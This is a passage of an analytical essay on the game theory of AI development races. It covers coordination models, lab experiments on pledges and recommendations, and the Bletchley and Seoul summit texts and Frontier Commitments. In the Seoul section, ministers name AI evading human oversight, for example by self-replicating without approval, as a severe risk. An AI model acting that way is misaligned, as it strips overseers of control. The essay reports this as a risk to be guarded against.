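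Baliga and Morris then let the first firm announce its cost. If each firm loses 1 when the other invests, a high-cost firm doesn't want the other to invest and tells the truth, so both firms can invest whenever the first one's cost is low. If each firm instead gains 1 when the other invests, a high-cost firm would claim that its cost is low. The second firm then has no reason to believe the announcement, and nobody invests in any equilibrium, even though joint investment is now slightly more attractive.

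A developer that will race whatever happens resembles the high-cost firm, and is also close to the "crazy type" that never stops in Fudenberg and Koh's model. It benefits from its rivals' restraint, so it will sign anything that encourages them to hold back. If a willing developer thinks there is more than a one-third chance that its rival is of this kind, the rival's signature cannot reassure it.

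A penalty for breaking the promise can make the signature informative. Suppose a developer that signs and then races loses k through embarrassment, lost customers or angry staff. The most a determined racer can gain by deceiving its rival is 1 (it gets 3 instead of 2), so if k is above 1 it does better not to sign. Farrell and Rabin make a similar point about cartels, where an invitation to collude becomes self-signalling if the punishment for cheating is bad enough. A smaller penalty can't keep determined racers from signing, but it still helps the others because it lowers the critical belief to (2 − k)/3. At k = 0.5, a developer needs to be only 50% sure of its rival. The insurance Avramopoulos proposes could have the same effect, since a payment of 1 to any developer that holds back alone also lowers the critical belief to 50%.

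### Why the announcement has to be public

The size of the audience matters as well as the content of the promise. *Rational Ritual* (Chwe, 2003) explains public ceremonies as ways of producing common knowledge. One of its examples is the advertisement that introduced Apple's Macintosh during the 1984 Super Bowl. The Macintosh was incompatible with other personal computers, so it was worth buying only if many other people bought it too. Because the advertisement ran during the most popular programme of the year, each viewer learned about the computer and also knew that millions of others had heard about it.

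In another of his examples, Egyptian President Anwar el-Sadat tried to raise the price of bread in 1977, and major riots followed. Later governments gradually made the loaves smaller or replaced some of the wheat flour with cheaper corn flour. People could notice that their own loaf had changed, but they couldn't tell how many others had noticed, and few people want to protest alone. By the same reasoning, a company that quietly weakens its safety framework should disturb its rivals' expectations less than one that announces the change, even if every rival's policy staff read both documents. A government that refuses to sign a summit declaration, by contrast, does so in front of everyone whose expectations the summit was meant to align.

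The players in a coordination problem don't have to want the same thing to the same degree. Chwe describes a protest with militants who will march if a few others do, moderates who wait for a large crowd, and hangers-on who don't care about the cause. This is still a coordination problem because nobody becomes less willing to join as the crowd grows. If developers differ in this way, a summit might need to persuade only the most willing, whose example would then bring in the next group. This is more hopeful than requiring each signatory to be 97% sure of every other, but it requires each group to see the previous one act.

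Public information also has a stronger influence than its accuracy warrants. In Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, each person wants to match an action to some unknown fact and also to stay close to what everyone else does. For AI, the fact could be how dangerous frontier models are. Each developer would have its own test results and would also have read a scientific report published for a summit. The weight it gives to the public report in equilibrium is

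α / (α + β(1 − r)),

where α is the precision of the public information, β is the precision of its private information, and r (between 0 and 1) is how much it cares about matching the others. If the two sources are equally precise and r is zero, the report gets half the weight. At r = 0.5 it gets two thirds, and at r = 0.8 it gets 83%.

Developers in this model are rational to rely on the report, because the others have read it too, which makes it a better guide to their behaviour than private tests are. Any error in the report also has a larger effect because they have all read it. Morris and Shin show that when people have good private information, a more precise public signal can leave them worse off by leading them to rely less on what they know themselves. A falsely reassuring summit report could make developers discount alarming results from their own laboratories.

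This model has only one equilibrium, whatever the values of α, β and r, so public information changes behaviour without selecting among equilibria. If developers became more cautious after a summit report, that alone would not show that they had moved from one equilibrium to another.

### An evaluator's signal as a correlating device

The declarations described so far are meant to get everyone to hold back all the time. Developers could instead agree to hold back only when they receive a shared signal. Aumann introduced the underlying idea, correlated equilibrium, in 1974. A device recommends an action to each player, possibly at random, and everyone knows how the device works. The recommendations form a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by ignoring its recommendation while the others follow theirs.

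Suppose an independent evaluator tests each new generation of models and publicly announces either "danger" or "clear". Both developers plan to hold back after "danger" and race after "clear". The payoffs are the same as in the original table. After "danger", each developer expects its rival to hold back, so it gets 4 by holding back too and 3 by racing. After "clear", each expects its rival to race, so it gets 2 by racing too and 0 by holding back. Neither gains by departing from the plan, so this is a correlated equilibrium, and it would still be one if the evaluator chose its announcement by tossing a coin.

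The arrangement becomes more valuable if the evaluator can detect danger. Suppose models are dangerous 30% of the time, and the original payoffs apply in those cases. When models are safe, going ahead together is worth 5 to each developer, holding back together is worth 4, and holding back alone is still worth 0.

| Signal | Both developers | Payoff for obeying | Payoff for disobeying alone |
|---|---|---|---|
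| Danger | hold back | 4 | 3 |
| Clear | go ahead | 5 | 0 |

Following the signal is worth 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 5 = 4.7 on average. Always holding back would be worth 4, and always going ahead would be worth 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 5 = 4.1. The evaluator helps the developers avoid the danger without giving up the benefits of safe models, and nobody has to enforce the recommendation.

This depends on the signal being public. A developer that hears "danger" in confidence will hold back only if it is at least two-thirds sure that its rival has heard the same warning and will act on it. It also depends on the payoffs. If a developer that races when its rival holds back gets 5 even when models are dangerous, as in the prisoner's dilemma, it will disobey a "danger" signal because obeying would get it only 4. A better test would not change that.

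An evaluator can also handle information that rivals would not want to share with each other. Farrell and Rabin point out that a mediator can ask each player for private information and promise to reveal only part of it, depending on what the other player says, which ordinary conversation may not allow. An evaluator could examine every developer's models and publish only a recommendation to hold back or go ahead. This would avoid the direct comparison of progress that can raise the risk in Armstrong and colleagues' model. The section on the network of national AI safety institutes covers whether they have played this part.

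Players who settle on joint restraint because it is focal keep to it until something changes their expectations, whereas players who follow a correlating device switch between outcomes as its signal changes, so somebody has to keep producing the signal. A correlating device still depends on what players expect, because following it is only one of several equilibria. If each developer expects the other to ignore the evaluator and race, each does best to ignore it too. A declaration that names the evaluator could lead developers to expect each other to follow its signals.

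### Whose announcement counts

Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, imagines two islands where people meet in pairs each day and choose to be friendly or aggressive. Two friendly people get 50 each, and two aggressive people get 20 each. When an aggressive person meets a friendly one, the aggressive person gets 40 and the friendly one gets 0. Friendliness is again the better choice only for someone who thinks the other person is more than two-thirds likely to be friendly. People on the first island expect friendliness, and people on the second expect aggression. The second island is poorer only because of what its people expect, but someone who is friendly there gets 0 instead of 20.

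Myerson argues that only someone the islanders see as an authority or leader can change such expectations, by identifying a better equilibrium for them. Everyone may already understand that friendliness would be better without their expectations changing. He treats coordinating expectations as one of the basic functions of political leadership. On this account, a summit's influence depends less on the quality of its arguments than on whether each developer expects the others to follow its hosts. A British prime minister might have that standing with a company in London but very little with one in Beijing.

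Myerson's *Justice, Institutions, and Multiple Equilibria* uses a party game to show the limits of such authority. Players wearing name tags each write down one player's name. If they all write the same name, everyone gets $100 and the person named gets $200. Just before they write, a stranger puts a crown on one player's head. The crown doesn't change the payoffs, but everyone may well write that player's name because each expects the others to. Now suppose instead that each player gets $100 whenever anybody writes that player's name. Everyone will write their own name, regardless of who wears the crown. Similarly, a summit declaration won't change what players do if a lone racer gets 5.

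The crown also depends on a shared culture, and may mean nothing where people mark their leaders with a staff. Myerson argues more generally that political institutions are equilibria in a more fundamental game, in which people obey an authority because they expect others to obey it. This implies that a summit loses authority when an important participant stops treating it as authoritative, because the others then have less reason to expect anyone to follow it.

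### Voluntary commitments with penalties

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) gives a more optimistic account of voluntary promises, but its model includes a penalty for breaking them. Two developers race through about 100 rounds towards a large prize. In each round, a developer either takes safety precautions, which cost money, or skips them and moves s times as fast. A developer that wins by skipping them may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has earned.

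The best policy depends on the probability of that disaster. When the prize is large, the group does better with precautions if the probability is above 1 − 1/s, but precautions risk-dominate recklessness only if the probability is above 1 − 1/(3s). For s = 1.5, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between these thresholds, everyone would be better off with precautions, but developers who copy whichever strategy has been most successful tend to end up skipping them. Below 33%, skipping precautions is better for everyone, and a rule that punished all risk-taking would suppress useful innovation.

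In Han and colleagues' model, developers can commit to precautions before they start. The commitment takes effect only if both agree, and a developer that refuses may take risks without punishment. If a developer agrees and then cheats, its partner or an outside institution can slow it down, though a partner that does this also slows itself. When the probability of disaster is low, most developers openly decline to commit. When it is in the lower part of the middle range, the most common strategy is to commit, keep the promise if the other side also commits, and punish cheats. Refusal is honest in this model, so a safety-minded developer can learn from it which rivals it should not hold back for.

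These benefits depend on the penalty. If punishing a cheat slows the punisher just as much, developers who commit and then skip precautions can survive. Han and colleagues call for an effective way to punish violators and suggest damaging their reputations. The Frontier Commitments are voluntary, as in this model, but lack its penalties. Relying on rivals to punish violators creates another coordination problem because, as Chwe notes, people usually want to join sanctions only if others do.

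### Three readings and what each predicts

Companies might have become more cautious after a summit for any of three reasons, which predict different responses to later events. In the focal-point explanation, the summit made companies expect restraint from one another. In the information explanation, they learned that frontier models were more dangerous than they had thought. In the regulation explanation, they signed voluntary promises to persuade governments that binding laws were unnecessary, and they kept those promises as long as laws remained a threat.

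| Later event | Focal point | New information about risk | Averting regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A major rival openly drops restraint | Restraint weakens | Little change | Little change while laws remain a threat |
| A private briefing reveals a new danger | Little change until others are known to have heard | Restraint grows | Little change |
| A powerful government withdraws | Restraint weakens | Little change | Restraint weakens |
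| A government passes a binding law | Restraint grows, as rivals become more predictable | Little change | Voluntary efforts beyond the law shrink |

Both the focal-point reading and the regulation reading predict that restraint will decline when a powerful government withdraws, so a withdrawal can't distinguish between them. Under the focal-point reading, companies conclude that their rivals are now less likely to hold back. Under the regulation reading, they conclude that the government is less likely to punish them with new laws if they don't hold back themselves. Even the information reading might predict some decline, if companies thought the government had learned something reassuring about the technology. As Morris and Shin's model suggests, a public act can affect beliefs about both the danger and other people's behaviour.

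A better test is a case in which a rival drops its restraint while the prospect of regulation stays the same. It is also useful to look at the opposite case, in which a government abandons plans for a law while every major developer is still visibly keeping its promises. Compliance should then decline under the regulation reading and hold steady under the focal-point reading. In practice the two changes rarely happen separately, because the companies most exposed to a government's change of policy are often one another's closest rivals. A company's stated reasons for changing its policy, including whether it names competitors or regulators, are therefore useful evidence, although it may blame a rival for a decision it wanted to take anyway.

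## Laboratory experiments on pledges, recommendations and races

Experimental economists have paid volunteers to play coordination games to test whether promises are as uninformative as Aumann argued or as helpful as Farrell and Rabin suspected. The experimenters set the payoffs and can add or remove a message while keeping everything else the same, which is impossible with a summit.

### Promises between two players

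In *Communication in coordination games*, Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992) had pairs play a stag hunt with no messages, a message from one player, or messages from both. The cautious move earned 800 points whatever the other player did. The cooperative move earned 1,000 if both players chose it and nothing otherwise. Charness reports that in the last 11 of 22 rounds, no pairs reached the 1,000-point outcome without messages, 53% did with one message and 90% did with two.

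A player who plans to be cautious in this game has no reason to mislead the other, since the cautious move always yields 800. Aumann's objection concerns games like the one between developers, where a player who races gains when the other is cautious.

Charness tested such a game in Barcelona with 252 participants, nearly all of them students. They played ten rounds in groups of six, changing partners each round. Two cooperators earned 90 pesetas each, and two cautious players earned 70 each. If only one player cooperated, the cautious one earned 80 and the cooperator earned 50, 10 or nothing, depending on the version. Cooperating had the higher expected payoff only if a player thought the other's chance of cooperating was above a threshold, which ranged from two thirds to seven eighths across the versions. The lower threshold equals the developers' critical belief. In the sessions with messages,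 one player in each pair wrote a move on a slip of paper, which the experimenters passed to the other player.

| Game and order of events | Messages promising cooperation | Pairs in which both cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, no message | none sent | 16% |
| Stag hunt, message before move | 95% | 86% |
| Stag hunt, move before message | 82% | 38% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, message before move | 79% | 2% |

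The jump from 16% to 86% is hard to reconcile with the claim that the message carries no information. The danger of cooperating alone made little difference. When one player could send a message first, both players cooperated in 84%, 88% and 86% of pairs in the three versions of the game.

The prisoner's dilemma sessions are just as relevant to the summits. Most of the student senders still promised in writing to cooperate, but only about one in ten kept the promise, and the receivers rarely believed it. Written promises worked only when, if the receiver believed the promise, keeping it was in the sender's interest.

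Results were much less predictable when senders had to choose their move before writing the message, the case in which Farrell found Aumann's argument compelling. Two of the six groups cooperated almost all the time, two soon gave up on cooperation, and two were still divided after ten rounds. After a cooperative message, players cooperated 7% of the time in one group and every time in another. The groups had the same instructions and payoffs, so they resemble Myerson's two islands, where only expectations differ. On the strictest statistical test, Charness could not distinguish this condition from one without messages.

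A summit declaration also differs from Charness's main condition in that everyone promises at once. Clark, Kay and Sefton tested this in 1997 with two players and payoffs that gave both a motive to mislead. Charness reports that players announced the cooperative move 81% of the time but chose it only 42% of the time, compared with 19% without messages. Even when both players had announced it, they followed through only half the time. In a repeat of the 1992 game, where nobody gains by lying, the figure was 96%. One would expect this gap from Aumann's reasoning, although messages still increased cooperation when players had a motive to mislead.

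Charness then used Clark and colleagues' payoffs with a single written message, and both players cooperated in 84% of pairs. He suggests that the difference may arise because two simultaneous promises are harder to interpret than one, because paper is more believable than a computer screen, or because students in different places expect different things of each other, but he doesn't claim to know which explanation is right. A joint signing by companies that would each benefit from the others' restraint is closer to Clark and colleagues' version, so the 86% figure is probably too optimistic a guide to Seoul.

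Group size is another reason for caution. Charness cites a 1990 experiment by van Huyck, Battalio and Beil in which small, fixed groups reached the best equilibrium and large groups did not, which is consistent with the arithmetic for sixteen signatories.

### Recommendations from a third party

Because the host of a summit is not one of the developers, the nearest laboratory equivalent to its recommendations is an "assignment", a non-binding message from the experimenter about what each player should do. Van Huyck, Gillette and Battalio (1992) studied assignments in *Credible assignments in coordination games*. A later paper, *Common and almost common knowledge of credible assignments in a coordination game*, built on their work using a stag hunt. Most participants failed to coordinate on the better outcome without an assignment, but most always managed it with one.

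The same experiment casts doubt on the idea that a declaration has to be public. The assignment worked equally well whether it was common knowledge or only what the experimenters called "almost common knowledge". *Talking Ourselves to Efficiency*, by contrast, found that players in a minimum-effort game were most likely to coordinate when advice from earlier players was public and everyone knew that everyone had it. In this game, a stag hunt for several people, the least committed player determines how well the group can do. A single doubter can ruin the result, so publicity may matter more there. If so, it should also matter when one company can undo all the others' restraint by racing.

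Third-party recommendations work less well when each player gains by leaving the effort to others. In *Credible assignments can improve efficiency in laboratory public goods games* (2005), groups of four decided how much to contribute to a common fund. The experimenters had difficulty getting them to follow a message that assigned everyone the most efficient contribution.

In *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, Duffy and Feltovich (2010) examined which recommendations people will follow. Their 192 participants, mostly undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh, played a game of Chicken against changing opponents. Each player could push or yield. If both pushed, they got nothing, and if both yielded, they got 7 each. If only one pushed, that player got 9 and the other got 3. In half of the 40 rounds, a computer drew a pair of recommendations and privately showed each player their own.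 Everyone knew the odds of each pair being drawn.

The odds of each recommendation differed between sessions. "Nash" recommendations told one player to push and the other to yield, with equal chances of either role. "Good" recommendations added a one-third chance that both would be told to yield, and "bad" recommendations added a one-in-five chance that both would be told to push. All three are correlated equilibria. "Very good" recommendations told both players to yield 80% of the time. They would have paid the most if everyone had followed them, but they are not an equilibrium. A player told to yield could be fairly sure the other had been told the same, and so would gain by pushing.

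| Recommendations | Average payoff if everyone follows | Share followed | Expected share if players ignored them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 6.3 | 73% | 53% |
| Nash | 6.0 | 67% | 50% |
| Bad | 4.8 | 54% | 48% |
| Very good | 6.8 | 60% | 58% |

Players mostly followed the good and Nash recommendations. They gave little weight to the bad ones, even though obeying was the best response to an opponent who also obeyed. When players were told to yield under the very good recommendations, they did so about three quarters of the time at first but only about half the time by the end. Recommendations worked well only when players had no reason to cheat and the result was better than what they could manage without help.

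An independent evaluator that announced "danger" or "clear" would have to meet both requirements, so even in a stag hunt, developers might disregard its warnings if following them left everyone worse off. Both players in a pair followed even the good recommendations only 53% of the time, and average earnings were not significantly higher than in rounds without recommendations.

People seem to disregard recommendations partly because they doubt that the other player will follow them. Duffy and Feltovich describe an earlier experiment by Cason and Sharma in which people followed recommendations about 80% of the time. The rate was usually higher when their opponent was a computer program that always followed recommendations.

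### Legal statements without penalties

Schelling's example of a third party is a bystander who steps into a junction with a broken traffic light and starts directing cars. Drivers obey because each expects the others to. McAdams and Nadler (2003), in *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance*, propose that law sometimes works this way, in addition to working through penalties and people's respect for it. They tested the idea with a Hawk/Dove game (also called Chicken), in which the two players prefer different equilibria but both want to avoid a fight.

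A message that pointed to one equilibrium made participants more likely to reach it, even when they could see that a mechanical spinner had chosen the message at random. When another participant delivered the message, the effect was significantly stronger than the spinner's only if the experimenters had selected that speaker on merit. An arbitrary signal can thus coordinate people with conflicting interests, which helps explain how a summit host with no power over the players could have influence. The choice of speaker can still matter, as Myerson's account of leadership suggests.

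In *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law* (2008), McAdams and Nadler replaced the abstract game with legal disputes while keeping penalties and legitimacy constant. A mandatory rule in a property dispute increased participants' willingness to comply only when the situation involved coordination. In a second experiment, a default contract rule became a focal point for negotiators. The first result matches Charness's finding on promises that pointing to an outcome helps when each person's best move depends on what the other will do.

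McAdams and Nadler also explain why a declaration might be useful in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where the threat of later retaliation can sustain cooperation. People who fish in the same bay could prevent overfishing by limiting licences, catches or fishing days. Any of these might be better than no limit, but the group has to settle on one before its members can tell who is cheating. If developers are in a game like this, a summit could help by choosing one standard of restraint. The Frontier Commitments only partly did this, because they left each company to set its own risk thresholds.

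### When the recommendation stops

The most useful experiment for testing whether the summits created fragile expectations would help a group settle on cooperation with a pledge, then remove the pledge without changing the payoffs. Duffy and Feltovich's experiment comes fairly close, because in half of the sessions players received recommendations for the first 20 rounds and none for the last 20.

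After the recommendations stopped, players behaved much like those who had not yet received any. Both players yielded in 31% of pairs, compared with 38% in the opening rounds of the other sessions, and both pushed in 17%, compared with 15%. None of the differences was statistically significant. The recommendations did not create a clear habit, which suggests that a correlating device works only while someone keeps running it.

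That may not apply to a declaration of joint restraint. The figures combine all four kinds of recommendation, including the two that players largely disregarded. The recommendations also varied at random from round to round, so players had no single outcome to continue with once the recommendations stopped. A group that has settled on joint restraint could keep to it from habit after the sponsor has left.

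Charness's sessions can't settle the matter, because senders wrote a new message every round. His groups without messages offer a hint. On average, their share of cooperative moves fell from 55–60% in the first two rounds to 35–40% in the last two, but some groups that began with a lot of cooperation kept much of it without any promises. If that also holds for developers, a government's withdrawal would do less damage to restraint that was already widespread than to restraint that was just starting.

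A leader can also lose influence without leaving. In *Fool Me Once*, Cooper, Hamman and Weber studied groups in which the leader had private information about an investment and often stood to gain more from it than the followers did. Leaders kept their credibility by sometimes passing up a chance to profit from advising the group to invest. Followers were then more likely to take their later advice. A summit host with its own commercial interest in AI is in a similar position.

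### An experiment framed as an AI race

In the stag hunts, players made one choice and then met a new partner. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had each participant compete against the same opponent over many rounds. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and 340 finished the experiment. The main regressions use 2,888 decisions from 338 participants.

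Each participant played a company in a technological race. In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. They then saw each other's choice and position. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, which makes nine rounds on average. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

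Choosing Unsafe also earned more points in each round. If both players chose Safe, each got 1 point, and if both chose Unsafe, each got 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player got 0.6. But choosing Unsafe also risked a setback at the end, which wiped out everything the player had earned in the race. Only a winner or a tied player could suffer a setback. Its probability was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. At the 60% maximum, a player who chose Unsafe half the time faced a 30% risk.

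Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data. They expected people to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected a person's taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict how often that person chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 56% of the time at both risk levels, and their choice of gamble did not predict how often they chose Unsafe.

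The researchers added the 10% condition later, where the share was 64%. That difference was statistically significant in a simple test but disappeared in the regressions. The three conditions also ran at different times, and South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group, 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group, so some of the difference may come from who took part.

### Behaviour and the equilibrium bounds

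Fernández Domingos and Han also calculate how many equilibria the race has if each player either always plays Safe or always plays Unsafe. Let r be the maximum risk. Two Safe players each expect 59 points, half the prize plus 1 point for each of nine rounds. An Unsafe player expects 121.6 × (1 − r) against a Safe rival, so Safe is the better reply to Safe when r is above about 0.515. Two Unsafe players each expect 68 × (1 − r), while a Safe player expects only 5.4 against an Unsafe rival, so Unsafe is the better reply to Unsafe when r is below about 0.921. Between these two values of r, it is an equilibrium for both players to play Safe and also for both to play Unsafe.

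When the maximum risk is 10%, the only equilibrium is for both to play Unsafe, while at 60% and 90% there are two equilibria. The critical belief calculated from the same payoffs is about 68% at a maximum risk of 60% but only about 3% at 90%, so someone choosing between these two strategies at 90% should play Safe even if the rival is very likely to play Unsafe. Participants nevertheless chose Unsafe equally often at 60% and 90%. At 10%, they chose Safe more than a third of the time, even though it was never the better reply.

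One explanation is that the bounds describe a simpler game than the one people played, since participants could change their move every round. Fernández Domingos and Han add two strategies that start with either Safe or Unsafe and then copy the rival's last move. Always playing Safe is then no longer an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels, because a rival can choose Unsafe once, stay half a step ahead and win with very little risk. At 10% and 60%, the equilibria involve playing Unsafe from the start. At 90%, the only equilibrium is to start with Safe and then copy the rival. But this version also predicts a sharp fall in unsafe play between 60% and 90%, which didn't happen. Their model of how strategies spread fits the data best when payoffs only weakly influence which strategies players adopt.

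This result is a reason for caution about formal models such as Roussel and colleagues', in which a greater danger lowers the confidence each state needs in the other. Participants in this experiment didn't respond to a similar change, even though the instructions stated the risk plainly. A summit that convinced governments of a greater danger could therefore improve the equilibria available in such a model without changing how governments behave. However, people playing for £2 may not have worked out the odds, and a government has more reason to do so.

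### How players responded to a rival's last move

Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns after their main predictions failed, so these results are exploratory. In the main regressions, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were roughly twice as high if the opponent had just done so. The focal-point reading predicts this response when a rival openly drops its restraint. Retaliation or fear of losing the race would produce the same pattern, and neither requires anyone to have formed expectations at a summit.

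The size of the effect is uncertain. In the type of regression the researchers had registered in advance, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057). That regression accounts for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout the race, so part of the larger estimate may reflect differences between pairs rather than one player's reaction to the other. Fernández Domingos and Han caution against treating the association as causal.

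The evidence for the title's claim, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, the player further ahead was less likely to switch to Unsafe, but this effect was barely significant in one version of the regression (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.11). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, being ahead did not make them less likely to choose it again. People who chose Unsafe in the first round also tended to choose it later, so early behaviour may matter.

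Players in this race could not send messages or make pledges, so the experiment offers no evidence on whether a declaration could have stopped unsafe play from spreading. It also leaves out the possibility of a shared catastrophe. A player who fell behind faced no risk of a setback, but a developer that loses the AI race could still suffer from a disaster caused by the winner.

### From volunteers to companies and states

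Charness's participants earned about $10 each and Duffy and Feltovich's about $15. A developer that holds back alone could lose a market worth billions, so there is no reason to expect the percentages to carry over. They could change in either direction. A company has more to lose than a student by trusting a rival, but it will also study its position for longer than someone spending 20 minutes on an online task. Most of these experiments kept players anonymous to prevent them from building reputations, and Charness expects reputation to make coordination easier outside the laboratory.

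Participants in the AI race experiment saw their rival's move as soon as both had chosen, but a developer may not learn until much later that a competitor has trained a more dangerous model. Participants also decided for themselves, while company and government leaders depend on backers who may not let them act on a rival's promise.

Experiments with students are better at testing general claims about how people reason. Aumann's argument doesn't depend on the players being students or the sums being small, so Charness's results count against it as a description of what people do. The failure of promises in his prisoner's dilemma probably carries over to companies too, since students broke their promises for a few pesetas and companies' promises are more expensive to keep. But an experimenter gives each player a payoff table, which nobody can do for OpenAI or the Chinese government. The experiments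 therefore can't show whether a lone racer's payoff is 3 or 5, and the contrast between 86% and 2% in Barcelona suggests that a declaration's effect depends heavily on that payoff.

Evidence from outside the laboratory has a different weakness, which is that the effect of attention is very hard to isolate. McAdams and Nadler turned to experiments because a real law usually draws attention to a behaviour, carries authority and threatens a penalty all at once. A summit also combines these influences, since companies sign a document in front of a prime minister whose government could later regulate them.

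## The texts of Bletchley and Seoul

In Charness's experiment, a message named one of two moves, so the receiver knew exactly what the sender had promised. The texts that governments and companies agreed at Bletchley and Seoul cover much more than restraint. To learn from them, a rival would have to ask what action the signatories named, what would trigger it, who had to act, and whether others could tell if they did. Developers need clear answers to the first three questions to know what to expect of each other, and an answer to the fourth to find out whether they were right.

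### What the governments agreed

| Text | Action | Trigger | Who acts | Could others check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | Study the risks together and write national policies | None | Each government, as its circumstances allow | Partly, since policies are usually public |
| Bletchley chair's statement | Test frontier models before and after release | A new generation of models | Governments and developers | Only if somebody publishes the tests |
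| Seoul Declaration | Cooperate on safety research and support institutes | None | The governments that signed | Partly, since institutes are visible |
| Seoul ministerial statement | Draw up proposals for shared risk thresholds | The approach of the Paris summit | The ministers' governments | Yes, if they publish the proposals |

The Bletchley Declaration, published by the UK government, is much more definite about the danger than about the response. Its 28 signatory governments warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" and resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act". They gave developers of unusually powerful systems a particularly strong responsibility for safety and encouraged them to be open about how they planned to measure and reduce harmful capabilities. Developers could not learn from the Declaration what any of these governments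 would do about the danger.

The chair's statement on testing came closer to naming an action. The ten governments, the EU and ten companies at that session agreed that models should be tested for dangerous capabilities before and after release. The governments also planned to share results, where they safely could, with other countries where the model would be used. But the UK government's record of the session contains nothing on what should happen if a model does badly, so two governments could both find the same model dangerous and have no agreed next step.

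The same ten governments and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration six months later. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces it with the next day's ministerial statement and an annex on cooperation between safety institutes. In the Declaration, the leaders only "note" the Frontier Commitments.

Ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative went further in their own statement, naming two capabilities that could pose severe risks: meaningfully helping non-state actors to develop or use chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for example by replicating without human approval. This is the closest the governments came to describing a red line. They also planned to identify thresholds at which the risks would be severe without mitigation, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration"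 before the Paris summit.

An ambition to develop proposals is very hard to break, but the public heard about a stronger commitment. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* announced that countries had agreed for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds, and Computer Weekly reported this under the headline *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk*. If a summit works through common knowledge, headlines matter, because far more people read them than read the statement. But the developers' policy staff presumably read the statement and knew that their rivals' staff had too.

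The shared thresholds did not follow. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) found that nobody had published a single authoritative set, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) still treats such thresholds as an emerging area.

China agreed to the Bletchley Declaration but to none of the other three texts. The Seoul Declaration is hardly more specific than the Bletchley one, so vagueness alone doesn't explain the difference. The Seoul signatories also promised to promote "democratic values", a phrase that does not occur in the Bletchley text. The documents don't show which governments had a chance to sign. Brazil and Ireland were at Bletchley but are also missing from the ministerial statement, while Mexico and New Zealand appear only at Seoul (New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration in October 2024). Whatever the reason for China's absence, the United States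 and China never agreed to describe the danger in terms of the ministers' two dangerous capabilities.

### The Frontier Commitments, outcome by outcome

The sixteen original signatories, nine of them American, were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened, the British government added the chipmaker Nvidia, the Californian developer Magic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.ai, as MLex (2025) reported. Three of the twenty signatories were then Chinese. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose new model had startled the industry a few weeks earlier, had not signed.

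The companies grouped their promises under three outcomes, which cover managing risk, accountability and transparency.

| Promise | Trigger | Who judges | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess severe risks | Each deployment, and training "as appropriate" | The company | What the company publishes |
| Set thresholds for intolerable risk | None | The company, with outside advice | The thresholds, if the company publishes them |
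| Hold back if mitigations cannot keep risks below the thresholds | The company's own finding | The company | A missing model, perhaps without a reason |
| Publish a safety framework | The Paris summit | Anyone | Whether the document exists |
| Report on how it keeps the other promises | None | The company decides what is too sensitive | The report, minus the exceptions |

Most of the substance is in the first outcome. A company must assess its models before deploying them, but before and during training it must do so only "as appropriate". It can keep its promise not to develop a dangerous model only if it notices the danger during training, yet the duty to assess is weaker at that stage than before deployment.

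Companies also agreed to explain how they chose their thresholds and to give specific examples of intolerable situations. They could define a threshold by what a model can do, by an estimate of risk, by the safeguards in place or by the setting in which people use the model. A capability threshold might be that a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, while a risk threshold would cap the probability of a certain number of deaths. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), which appeared a month after the summit, notes that companies were increasingly choosing capability thresholds and that it was unclear whether these kept risk acceptable.

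A closing definition in the full text in AGORA adds that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but it doesn't name an assessor. Neither does the second outcome, accountability, which consists of internal governance, with roles, responsibilities and enough resources to carry out the other promises.

Under the third outcome, companies may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal more commercial secrets than the benefit to society justifies. They should still share more with trusted actors such as their home governments. They must also explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing their models and checking their conduct, so a company could comply by saying that none do.

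The companies agreed that their thresholds should align with international agreements to which their home governments were party, which could have brought their separate thresholds together. If the 27 governments that joined the ministerial statement had agreed on shared thresholds before the Paris summit, the companies could have adopted them. Zhipu AI would still have been an exception, because it was the only original signatory whose home government had not joined the statement.

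The Frontier Commitments also don't require companies to respond to one another's decisions. If Anthropic announced that it was holding back a model that had crossed its threshold, the commitments would not require OpenAI and Google to pause similar models or even test them again. Each signatory promised to hold back whether or not its rivals did. A promise to hold back as long as the others did would have suited a stag hunt better, but the companies would have needed a way to tell whether their rivals were holding back.

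### A date and a limit

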